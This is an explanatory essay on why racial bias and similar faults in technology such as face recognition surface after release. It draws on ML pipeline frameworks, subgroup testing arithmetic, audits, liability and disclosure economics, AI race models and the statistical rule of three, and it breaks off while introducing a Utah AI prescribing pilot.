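# Why technology harms such as racial bias are found after release, and what earlier testing and independent audits can do

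## How products are built, tested and released, and where bias can enter

A technology product is racially biased when how well it works, or how it treats people, depends on their race. Like many other faults in technology, this bias is often found only after release, the point at which a company sells the product, opens it to users or uses it on people. Face recognition software, a well-studied case, has become far more accurate over the past decade, but it still makes more errors on Black people, women, East Asians and older people than on others, according to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, a US science-policy organisation. In 2020 police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he had not committed, after a face recognition search returned him as a possible match for a grainy photo of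 a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail.

The fault in such a case can lie with the people who collected the training photos, those who tested the software or approved it for sale, or the officers who used it. Working out who is at fault takes some knowledge of how such products are built, tested and released.

### From an idea to a trained model

Face recognition relies on machine learning, in which developers have a program adjust itself to many examples instead of writing rules for it. Developers call the resulting program a model. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) go through the steps of making a model and identify six places where harm to particular groups can begin. They object to the habit of blaming "biased data" for everything, because the phrase is too broad to suggest a remedy.

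Suppose a company wants to build a face-matching tool. Its product managers and funders first decide what the tool is for. One-to-one matching checks whether two photos show the same person, as at a passport gate. One-to-many matching searches a gallery of known faces for a likeness, as when a police officer submits a photo of an unknown person. Travellers at a passport gate stand still in good light, unlike suspects filmed by a shop camera. The Federation of American Scientists puts errors at about one in 1,000 in good conditions. It reports that accuracy with surveillance images is much lower, harder to measure and apparently more uneven between groups.

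If the company chooses the police market, its customers will search galleries of arrest photos. Where police have arrested Black people at higher rates, those galleries contain more Black faces than a representative sample of the public would, so a Black passer-by is more likely to resemble someone in them. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, which exists even when the data are perfectly accurate, because the world they record is unequal. Engineers won't find it by checking the photos for mistakes, so someone has to consider at the outset who is in the gallery. *Appendix A* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework for managing AI risks lists domain experts and members of affected communities among the people with a part in design.

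Data engineers then gather photos, usually from existing sources. Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential early collection, came from Yahoo! news stories and their captions. MS-Celeb-1M holds ten million pictures of about 100,000 public figures. Commercial makers generally do not give details of their training data, and may not themselves know who is in a collection this large. If a collection has too few pictures of some group, the model will be less reliable for that group, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. Their example is ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled images. About 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on it was worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom in photos from Pakistan or India. Representative sampling does not fix this, because a group that makes up 5% of the population would also make up 5%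 of the sample, leaving the model few examples to learn from.

Training a system on equal numbers of photos from each group sometimes reduces bias, but *Frequency Matters* (2025), a study of face recognition, cites earlier experiments on men and women in which it did not necessarily do so.

Labelling comes next. For the face tool, a label records which person a photo shows, and a caption writer, a user or a paid worker supplies it. Such a label is either right or wrong. In many other products, the label is a proxy for what the developer wants to measure, such as an arrest for a crime or a rating for an applicant's ability. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She improves it by collecting more photos of women. A colleague tries the same remedy on a model that rates women job candidates too low, but it doesn't help. More data improved the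 smile detector because it had too few examples of women, but the hiring model was trained on human ratings that were unfair to women, so adding more of them repeated the bias.

During training, machine-learning engineers feed the model pairs of photos. An automatic procedure adjusts tens of millions of numbers inside the model so that the similarity score rises for two photos of the same person and falls for photos of different people. The engineers try several versions and keep the one that does best on photos they have set aside. Bias can enter through how they define "best". If they rank versions by overall accuracy, they may choose one that is slightly more accurate for white men but much less accurate for Black women than another version. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), which uses a later version of Suresh and Guttag's list, calls modelling choices that widen such gaps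 "learning bias".

### Testing, and how an average hides a subgroup

After training, engineers test the model on photos that were not in the training data and report the result, often as a single number. Suppose the test set has 1,000 photos, 50 of which show Black women, and the model is wrong on 20% of those 50 and 1% of the other 950. It would make 10 errors on the photos of Black women and about 10 on the rest, for an overall accuracy of about 98%.

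The overall error rate is each subgroup's error rate multiplied by its share of the test set, added up:

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%

Black women's share of 0.05 limits how much their results can affect the score. Cutting their error rate to 1%, the same as everyone else's, would raise the score only from 98% to 99%. If the tool failed on every one of them, it would still score 94%. At the current error rates, an average that weighted the two groups equally would show 10.5% errors, which would make the fault hard to miss. Suresh and Guttag recommend such averages, along with separate results for each subgroup.

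The invented numbers are close to real ones. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% in IJB-A, two benchmarks (shared test sets) for face analysis. Commercial products that did badly on those women therefore lost few points on the benchmarks, which helps explain why their makers thought them fit for use. An unbalanced benchmark also affects later products, because developers design them to score well on it.

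To measure performance for each subgroup, a tester needs photos labeled by subgroup. For its 2019 test, NIST used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, labeled with age, sex, and race or country of birth. The images came from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. A company that trained on photos from the web may have no such labels, but it could pay to get them using existing methods.

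Overall accuracy also combines two kinds of error. A false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. A false positive is a match between two different people, which in a police search can put an innocent person under suspicion. Raising the threshold, the similarity score above which the tool reports a match, reduces false positives but increases false negatives. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the page that collects the agency's face recognition results by age, sex and race, explains why one threshold can produce different error rates for different groups. False negatives depend heavily on picture quality, so poor lighting of dark skin increases them. False positives differ between groups even in excellent photos, because similarity scores for pairs of strangers tend to be higher in some groups than in others. Too few training photos of a group can cause this.

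A one-to-many search magnifies the difference. For example, a search might compare a photo of someone who is not in the gallery with photos of 10,000 people from the same group. If each comparison has a false positive rate of 0.00003 and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.00003)^10,000, or about 26%. For a group with ten times that false positive rate, the chance is about 95%. The 0.00003 figure is the overall rate for which NIST sets the threshold when it compares false positives between groups. NIST warns that some search software does not work as a series of one-to-one comparisons, and testers have to measure it separately.

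### Launch review, release and monitoring

The tool needs approval before it goes on sale, usually from managers who answer to senior executives and a board. NIST regards it as best practice to separate the people who verify a model from those who build it. Reviewers have no reason to delay the launch if they see only the 98%. If they also see the 20%, they have to judge how large a gap is acceptable, usually without an agreed limit. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, point out that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and suggest that AI developers could set similar limits for unequal error rates.

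After a product is released, the buyer makes many of the decisions about its use. A police force's procurement staff choose the product, its technicians connect it to a gallery, and its officers decide which photos to submit and what to do with the results. A tool that its maker tested on clear portraits may be used to search for a hooded face. Suresh and Guttag call it deployment bias when the way a model is used doesn't match the problem it was meant to solve. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI, describes a common form, in which people let a product make a decision it was meant to help them make. Having an officer check every match is a limited safeguard. The Federation of American Scientists observes that the software is often more accurate than people and that its errors fall on the difficult cases, so the officer may be unable to correct them.

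More than one company may be involved in making a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of general-purpose AI into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release, and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages. For example, when one firm's customer-service chatbot runs on another firm's model, each firm may assume that the other has tested for bias.

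After release, the maker can gather complaints, track errors and send out corrected versions, but only if it learns of the errors. If an officer looks at a false match and discards it, there may be no record that anything went wrong. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list late or missing information about the right answer as an obstacle to checking systems in use. AI agents carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the boundary between testing and release as blurred for these systems, whose behaviour in use is hard to predict from earlier tests.

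### Audits and impact assessments

A product can pass its engineering tests and still do harm. Raji and colleagues compare this to a power station that runs reliably but pollutes its surroundings. Audits and impact assessments are meant to identify the harms that engineering tests miss.

In an internal audit, a company's own staff systematically check a product and how it is developed. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed one to run during development and finish before launch. The auditors first establish what the product is for and whom it may affect. They interview the engineers, list ways the product could fail, collect the records of its data and models, and note what is missing. Then they test the product, prioritizing the most serious failures, and either agree on repairs with the product team or advise the company to drop the project. For the face tool, they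 could open the training set and count the faces, which outsiders can rarely do. But they work for the company whose product they are judging, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge the risk that such audits become reputation management.

In a third-party audit, an organisation separate from both the maker and the buyer checks a product against stated criteria. For the face tool, the criterion might be a maximum false positive rate for every subgroup. An auditor's access limits what it can examine. In the scheme of Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams have full access to a model's workings, while trusted third parties have partial access, such as documents and controlled tests. Outside researchers, civil society groups and users can only submit inputs and examine the outputs. Outside checks tend to come after release, when people have already been harmed, though a company could commission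 one sooner.

An impact assessment is a written forecast, made before release, of whom a system may harm and how, with planned remedies. Work on it can start before there is anything to test. An assessment of the face tool would have to cover who is in the gallery, what an officer may do based on a match, and how a wrongly matched person could clear their name. This could reveal the problem with arrest photos, which an accuracy test would miss. It would not produce the 20% figure, because that requires running the tool on photos.

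### The Collingridge dilemma

Checks do the most good early, when a product is easiest to change, but that is also when people know least about what it will do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known statement of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that by the time a technology's harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

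Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that to avoid a harm, people must know that a technology causes or will cause it while they can still change the technology. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time the harm was clear, so much depended on cars that changing them meant changing many other things too.

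Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo, and to keep several technical options open. For the face tool, that could mean releasing it first to one police force, under a contract the force can end, and then to others as results come in. Croy objects that this flexibility also costs money, and that a developer who could predict nothing would not know how much of it to buy. He sees prediction as a matter of degree. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the car.

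His objection has force for racial bias. Face-matching tools are now a familiar kind of product, and a maker can measure its tool's error rate on Black women by testing it on labelled photos. The dilemma applies better to how officers will use the tool in five years. Software may be easier to change than a country's roads, since a maker can send out a new version overnight, but a new version does not undo an arrest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall a model once they have let the public download it.

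### Three explanations for a late discovery

When a harm comes to light after release, there are three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The harm may have been impossible to find earlier, because it arose from a use that began only after release or was too rare to appear in any test of a practical size. In that case, more testing beforehand would have achieved little, and staged release and close monitoring would be better remedies. A competent test from before release that covered the affected group and found nothing wrong would be good evidence for this explanation.

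A harm may go unnoticed until after release because nobody ran a test that would have found it. The tool that scores 98% is an example if its maker never separated the results by subgroup. The usual signs are that no subgroup test exists and that outsiders find the fault using methods that were available before release. An audit or a legal duty to test could help.

A company may also release a product even though someone there knows about the problem. In that case, more measurement would change little by itself, and the more important questions are who had the authority to stop the launch and what they stood to lose by delaying it. The evidence is mostly in documents from before release, such as test results and internal warnings, which outsiders rarely see unless a court or regulator makes them public or someone leaks them.

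Real cases can mix not looking for a fault with knowing about it. A company may skip a test because it suspects what the result will be. An engineer may know of a gap that the executive who approves the launch never hears about. A company may also know about one fault in a product but never look for another. For example, the maker of the face tool might never have measured its error rate on Black women, even if it knew that officers would feed the tool blurred pictures from shop cameras.

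## Economic theory: why a company may release early and test little

A company may leave a product untested out of carelessness, or because it has calculated that testing would cost more than it would bring in. Economists study the second case with models that derive what a firm would do from assumptions about what it wants and knows. Nearly all the models discussed here assume that the firm wants profit.

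### Patches and market size

Software makers can fix a product after selling it by sending out a patch. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, model how this affects the release date. A firm that waits can remove more bugs before release, but it starts selling later. If it releases early, it has to spend money on patches. The central assumption is that a patch has a fixed cost, because programmers write it once and sending it to another customer costs almost nothing.

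An example with invented figures shows why the number of customers matters. Suppose that delaying a program for a month to remove a fault costs the firm $1 per customer in lost sales. Releasing the program and fixing it later costs $2 million for writing the patch, plus 20 cents per customer because the fault annoys them. With 1 million customers, waiting costs $1 million and patching costs $2.2 million, so the firm waits. With 10 million customers, waiting costs $10 million and patching costs $4 million, so the firm releases the program with the fault. The two costs are equal at 2.5 million customers.

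A carmaker that repairs faulty cars after selling them pays for each repair. If delaying the sale to fix the fault costs $1 per car and repairing it later costs $3, delaying is cheaper whether the company sells a thousand cars or a million. Arora and colleagues accordingly find that market size affects the quality of software at release but not the quality of physical goods. When costs are comparable, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods would, and spends more on support afterwards.

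Their less expected result is that the software monopolist still releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. A monopolist keeps its price high, so fewer people buy the program than would benefit from it, which makes waiting more attractive. If everyone who would benefit got the program, each month of delay would mean a greater total loss of benefit, and it would be better to release earlier and patch more.

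In a working paper of the same name, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) add a competitor to their model and find that the firm offering customers greater value always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers get it sooner and with better support. Patching and early release also reinforce each other, since a firm that invests more in its ability to patch can enter the market sooner.

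Many programs now run on the seller's computers, and customers use them over the internet. *Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) finds that, compared with a seller whose customers run the program themselves, a seller of hosted software does best by releasing it earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller share of them, even though it bears more of the cost of those defects. The hosted seller also earns more. The paper also finds that the number of defects left after patching can be lower than the socially efficient number, so a buggy release does not by itself prove that a firm tested too little.

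### What real use teaches

Early release gives people a useful product sooner, and their use of it reveals faults that testers would miss. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, point out that testers often cannot reproduce a customer's error, even with the same input, because the cause lies in the customer's combination of software and files. Automatic error reports capture that information. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day by 2010. Microsoft's chief executive wrote in 2002 that error reporting had helped the company eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP with one update.

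August and Niculescu put this into an equation. The number of new bugs found in a given period is the number still in the program multiplied by a detection rate. Before release, the rate depends on the firm's testers. After release, it is the number of users, times the share who send reports, times what each of those users contributes. If testers find 5% of the remaining bugs in a month and half a million reporting users find 20%, the program improves four times as fast after release, but customers put up with the bugs in the meantime, and the firm loses goodwill and sells more slowly. Partly for this reason, a higher rate of reporting does not always favour an earlier release, and sometimes the firm does better to wait.

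Testing can also continue after release. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) cites a 2012 model by Jiang and colleagues in which a firm keeps testing while customers use the product. The firm releases earlier and with more bugs, but the product fails less often over its lifetime. Gal-Or and colleagues model bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately. In their basic model, a firm that can run a bounty programme profitably gains less from further delay, so it releases earlier. They advise firms to use bounties in addition to thorough testing, since a firm also needs staff to check reports and issue safe fixes.

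Firefox's move to a shorter release cycle gives this view some support. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* compared the browser before and after the change and found that users did not encounter significantly more bugs after release. Developers also fixed bugs faster, but the program crashed sooner after a user started it.

All this depends on someone noticing the fault and reporting it. A crash interrupts the user, and the program can report it automatically. But when a hiring tool scores a qualified Black applicant too low, the employer sees a tool that seems to work, and the applicant never sees the score. In August and Niculescu's equation, each user would contribute almost nothing to finding such a fault, so a million users might find it no faster than a hundred.

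### External harm

The patching models are about sellers and their customers. The applicant in the last example is neither, and nor is a suspect whom a police force's software misidentifies or a patient whose hospital bought a diagnostic tool. Economists call harm to these third parties external, and the product's price does not reflect it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Racial bias in hiring can cause harm that is all three, since each applicant may lose only a small chance of an interview and has no way of knowing it.

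Suppose a company could spend another month testing a product. The month would cost it $6 million in labour and lost sales, and there is a 50% chance that the test would find a serious fault. If the fault stayed in the product, it would cost the company $3 million and outsiders $20 million. The expected benefits of testing, before subtracting its cost, are:

For the company: 0.5 × $3 million = $1.5 million

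For society: 0.5 × ($3 million + $20 million) = $11.5 million

The company would be $4.5 million worse off on average if it ran the test, so it skips it. Society, which includes the company, would be $5.5 million better off. The company's decision would change if it expected to pay a large enough share of the outside harm. With a share *s*, it breaks even when

0.5 × ($3 million + *s* × $20 million) = $6 million

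which gives *s* = 0.45. It would run the test only if it expected to pay more than 45% of what outsiders lose.

The example assumes that the company cares only about its average profit, not about risk or the outsiders. It also assumes that the company can repair any fault it finds for free, and that a fault it doesn't find does all its damage before anyone can patch it. The example treats the $6 million as a cost to society as well, which is not quite right. If some of the lost sales go to a competitor, society loses less than the company does, but customers who have to wait for a useful product lose something too. A real test may also miss a fault, especially a rare one.

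Different numbers can favour early release. If a quick patch would limit the outside harm to $5 million, society's expected benefit from the test would be only $4 million, and skipping it would be the right choice for society as well as the company. The patching models are most convincing in cases like this, where faults come to light quickly and a patch undoes most of the damage. They are less convincing for a hiring tool, since a patch does not give a rejected applicant the job.

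The cost of the test matters as much. If the test cost $1 million, the company would run it for its own benefit. Once a maker has photos labelled by race, reporting a face recognition tool's errors separately for each group should cost far less than a month's delay. The worked example therefore better explains why companies skip slow, expensive tests than why they skip cheap ones. A company may skip a cheap test because nobody there thought of it or because someone preferred not to know the result.

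### Liability

Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, sets out the standard economic theory of how this affects care. A company spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that causes harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the total cost:

*x* + *p(x)h*

Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, and its probability is 10% if the company spends nothing on care. The expected total of harm and spending on care is then $10 million. Spending $4 million lowers the probability to 3% and the total to $7 million. Spending $8 million lowers the probability only to 2%, and the total returns to $10 million. The company should therefore spend $4 million.

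Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Its expected cost is the same as society's, so it chooses to spend $4 million. Under negligence, the more common rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts set the standard at $4 million, the company can spend that and owe nothing, which is cheaper than spending less and paying damages. In theory, both rules produce the right amount of care.

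Shavell describes several reasons this can fail, one of which is that victims may not know who harmed them. If a company has to pay in only one case out of five, it expects to pay 20% of the harm, and the company in the worked example would test only if it expected to pay at least 45%. Courts could make up for this by multiplying damages by five, or in general by 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability that the company has to pay. In the worked example, damages above 2.25 times the harm would be enough to make the company test.

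Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that running the legal system costs a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim. If each victim loses less than a lawsuit would cost, nobody sues, even when a little care would have prevented all the harm. A small company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, and so has too little reason to prevent it.

Another weakness of negligence is that courts must know how much care was right. They tend to leave out behaviour that outsiders cannot easily judge, such as a firm's research and development. A company that skips subgroup tests could hope that a court will not consider this careless, particularly if its competitors skip them too. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 US case about tugboats, which established that courts judge a company by what is reasonable rather than by what is common in its industry. Courts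 may use guidance such as NIST's risk framework as evidence of what is reasonable, even where it is voluntary.

### The incentive not to know

The discussion so far has assumed that the company knows how dangerous its product is. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, considers a company that has to find out. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarise the result in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. Strict liability gives a company the right incentive to learn about risks, because it pays for the harm whether or not it knew of them, and knowledge helps it spend its money on the care that does the most good. Under negligence, the result depends on the exact rule, particularly whether courts consider only the care a company took or also its decision whether to investigate the risks. Kaplow and Shavell, in another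 1992 paper, argue that negligence can even lead companies to seek too much information, because a company that meets the standard of care escapes liability altogether.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that, under either liability rule, insurance can make a company worse off if it learns how dangerous its product is, even when the information is free. Suppose a company that does not know the danger pays $2 million for insurance and precautions together. If it investigates, it has an even chance of learning that it should pay $0.5 million or $3 million. The average, $1.75 million, is lower because the company can match its precautions to the danger. But a cautious company may still prefer a certain $2 million to the risk of having to pay $3 million.

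Their model assumes that courts work perfectly. Real courts rely heavily on documents, which gives companies another reason to avoid information. A test showing that a face recognition tool is wrong on 20% of Black women would help its maker repair the tool. But if the maker released it anyway, or the repair failed, the test would also help a wrongly arrested woman prove that the maker knew about the errors. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, and that companies have sometimes lost cases over internal messages about risk. Its example is Grimshaw v. Ford, a lawsuit over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, describes a similar problem in cyber insurance, where companies bury investigators' findings after an attack to avoid creating evidence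 of negligence, so others cannot learn from them.

Testing also gives the company a chance to fix the fault and avoid the lawsuit, which weakens this incentive. A company gains from ignorance only if it expects to be unable or unwilling to act on a bad result, or expects the courts to be lenient with a company that didn't know about the fault.

### What buyers can see

Customers put less pressure on a company to make its product safer when they can't judge the risks. Shavell notes that if buyers knew a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for a risky one, and its maker would have the right incentive to improve it even without liability. But a face recognition tool is hard to judge from a sales presentation, and a company with bad results need not show them.

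Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, ask whether the law should force companies to publish what they know about their products' risks. In their model, each company can pay to learn how much harm its product does to customers. If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish only good results. When a company publishes nothing, buyers are only somewhat suspicious, because they cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never ran the test.

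Forced disclosure gives buyers whatever information a company has, but it also gives the company less reason to test. Suppose a product would earn $10 million if buyers knew it was safe and $4 million if they knew it was risky, with both equally likely. It would earn $6.5 million if buyers knew the company had no information about its safety. Under forced disclosure, a company that tests earns $7 million on average before paying for the test, which is $0.5 million more than if it doesn't test. Under voluntary disclosure, a company that discloses nothing might earn $6 million, since buyers suspect it could be hiding a bad result. A company that tests then earns $10 million half the time and $6 million the other half, or $8 million on average, which is $2 million more than if it doesn't test. If the test costs $1 million, the company will run it only if it can hide a bad result.

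Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure of product risks can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure can lead companies to test more, so buyers hear about more safe products, and this can outweigh the companies' silence about risky ones. Under strict liability the two rules have the same effect, because buyers receive compensation for any harm and so do not need to know the risk.

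In this model the harm falls on customers, who have a reason to care about it. An employer may care less about how a hiring tool treats rejected applicants, unless it fears a lawsuit or bad publicity, as some buyers do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, and shows how profit could encourage both the supplier and the businesses to invest in safety. The paper measures welfare by economic results in that market, so it offers less reassurance about people outside the market.

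### Rules that make ignorance costly

Strict liability removes the legal advantage of not knowing, but fault-based rules can have a similar effect. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on what it means for a company to know something, gives the example of a medical AI trained mainly on data from one demographic group. The company is negligent if it never sets up the standard tests for bias in other groups, reckless if it goes ahead when its own checks show that the system is unreliable, and wilfully blind if it avoids a good test because the test would reveal the truth. If a court treats the missing test as a fault, a company has less reason to leave it out.

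Lawmakers can also require the test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that forced disclosure would have no drawback if regulators could perfectly control how much companies find out. Actual rules are much narrower. US bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic. A rule that required an accuracy test for face recognition but not separate results by race would leave a similar gap.

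A duty to keep records would counter the advice not to write things down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that when outsiders can examine a company's records, courts and the public can compare how well developers manage risk, and developers could then compete on safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends disclosure requirements, clearer liability, and an easy, anonymous way to report incidents.

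A company could also be required to deposit money before release. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes this for artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities). A developer would get the deposit back only after a safe release, and could lose it for releasing a system without independent certification, whether or not a catastrophe followed. In the worked example, testing leaves the company $4.5 million worse off, so any deposit above that amount would make testing cheaper than releasing without a certificate. This approach would not require victims to prove anything, but someone would have to decide what a certificate requires.

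### Racing to be first

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme version of this competition, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The enmity *e* ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that finds a rival's success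 as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. It also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. No team gains from changing its safety level when these two effects are equal:

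*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. With half as much enmity, two teams would take every precaution and the chance would be zero. A larger *μ* also reduces the danger, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

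Armstrong and colleagues find that disaster becomes more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. For the two teams with full enmity, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind has to take more risk to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, extra teams make it more likely that the winner is strong enough not to need to cut corners.

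Two features of this race limit how well it applies to racial bias. Only one team wins, whereas several makers of face recognition or hiring software can share a market, so a company loses less by coming second and has less reason to rush. But a disaster in the model destroys the winner's gains, while the maker of a biased hiring tool may keep its profits and so has less reason to hold back than the teams in the model do.

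Later race models differ on whether companies can avoid cutting safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose AI becomes more dangerous as its abilities run further ahead of safety research. The firms can both pause until safety research catches up, provided their AI's abilities are not already too far ahead, but they may also both keep racing. Pausing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, the danger is greater or the firms care more about the future. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which firms find it harder to hold back when they can hide their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite, because in their model a team takes risks when it knows that a rival is close. Firms that have agreed to slow down, however, need to see that the other is doing so.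 Whether openness between competitors helps therefore depends on whether they have any such understanding.

### What the models leave unproved

These models show that a profit-seeking firm could have reasons to skip a test, but not that a particular firm skipped one for those reasons. Showing that would require the firm's own estimates of the cost of a delay, the likelihood of a fault and the damages it would pay, and the firm may never have made them. The reason can't be inferred from the product, which would be the same whether the company skipped a $6 million test after careful calculation or never thought of running it.

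Some evidence on competition comes from real companies, but it concerns repairs after release. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) used flaws shared by several vendors' products to estimate how competition affects the time a vendor takes to issue a patch. They found that rivals in the same market affected this time, as did vendors in other markets that shared the flaw. A study of web browsers by Jo, cited in *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019), found that vendors responded better to security flaws when fewer companies dominated the market. That fits the idea that competition can harm safety, but browsers are free, and makers of paid products may behave differently.

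*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the race models in the laboratory with a game for two players, each running an imaginary company. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces the game and describes its rules. In each round, a player makes either a safe move, which advances the company by 1 step, or an unsafe move, which advances it by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, and the players cannot predict when it will end. The leader wins a prize, but unsafe moves increase the risk that a company loses everything it has earned.

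In theory, if two players could choose only between always playing safe and always playing unsafe, both would play unsafe if that carried less than about a 52% risk of losing everything. Between 52% and 92%, the outcome is stable if both play safe or both play unsafe. Above 92%, it is stable only if both play safe. In the experiment, falling behind led players to make unsafe moves. This supports the idea that a lagging competitor will cut corners, but the players risked only their own winnings and could not harm outsiders.

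## Statistical theory: what testing before release can and cannot find

Even a company that wants to find its product's faults can run only a limited number of tests. How much it learns depends mostly on how common the faults are and how closely the test cases resemble real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester tries a product *n* times and it never fails. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a short run of trials can easily miss a rare failure. If the product fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the result of one trial does not affect another, the chance of seeing no failures is

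(1 − *p*)^*n*

The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean result becomes. By convention, statisticians call a result surprising when its chance is below 5%. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

When a product passes every trial, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its failure rate: 3 divided by the number of trials. After 300 flawless trials the bound is 1%, because a product that fails 1% of the time gets through 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. The true rate may be much lower. A tester who wants more certainty can replace the 3 with a larger number, such as 4.6 for 99% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends choosing the confidence level deliberately in small early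 studies of new treatments.

Drug makers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, describes this as a regulatory requirement and notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as one sex or age group. In that case, *n* is the number of people in the subgroup, so the bound is higher.

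The bound means little if nobody would have noticed a failure. When readers see a claim that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

The rule also applies only when the tester expects to see no failures. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate was probably below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases, so they added a comparison group. A test for racial bias usually needs a comparison too, because most products make some errors with people of every race.

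### Staged release in Utah

In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Adults fill in a questionnaire and use a phone to scan their faces from five angles. The system chooses from a list of approved creams and other topical treatments. It does not treat severe acne.

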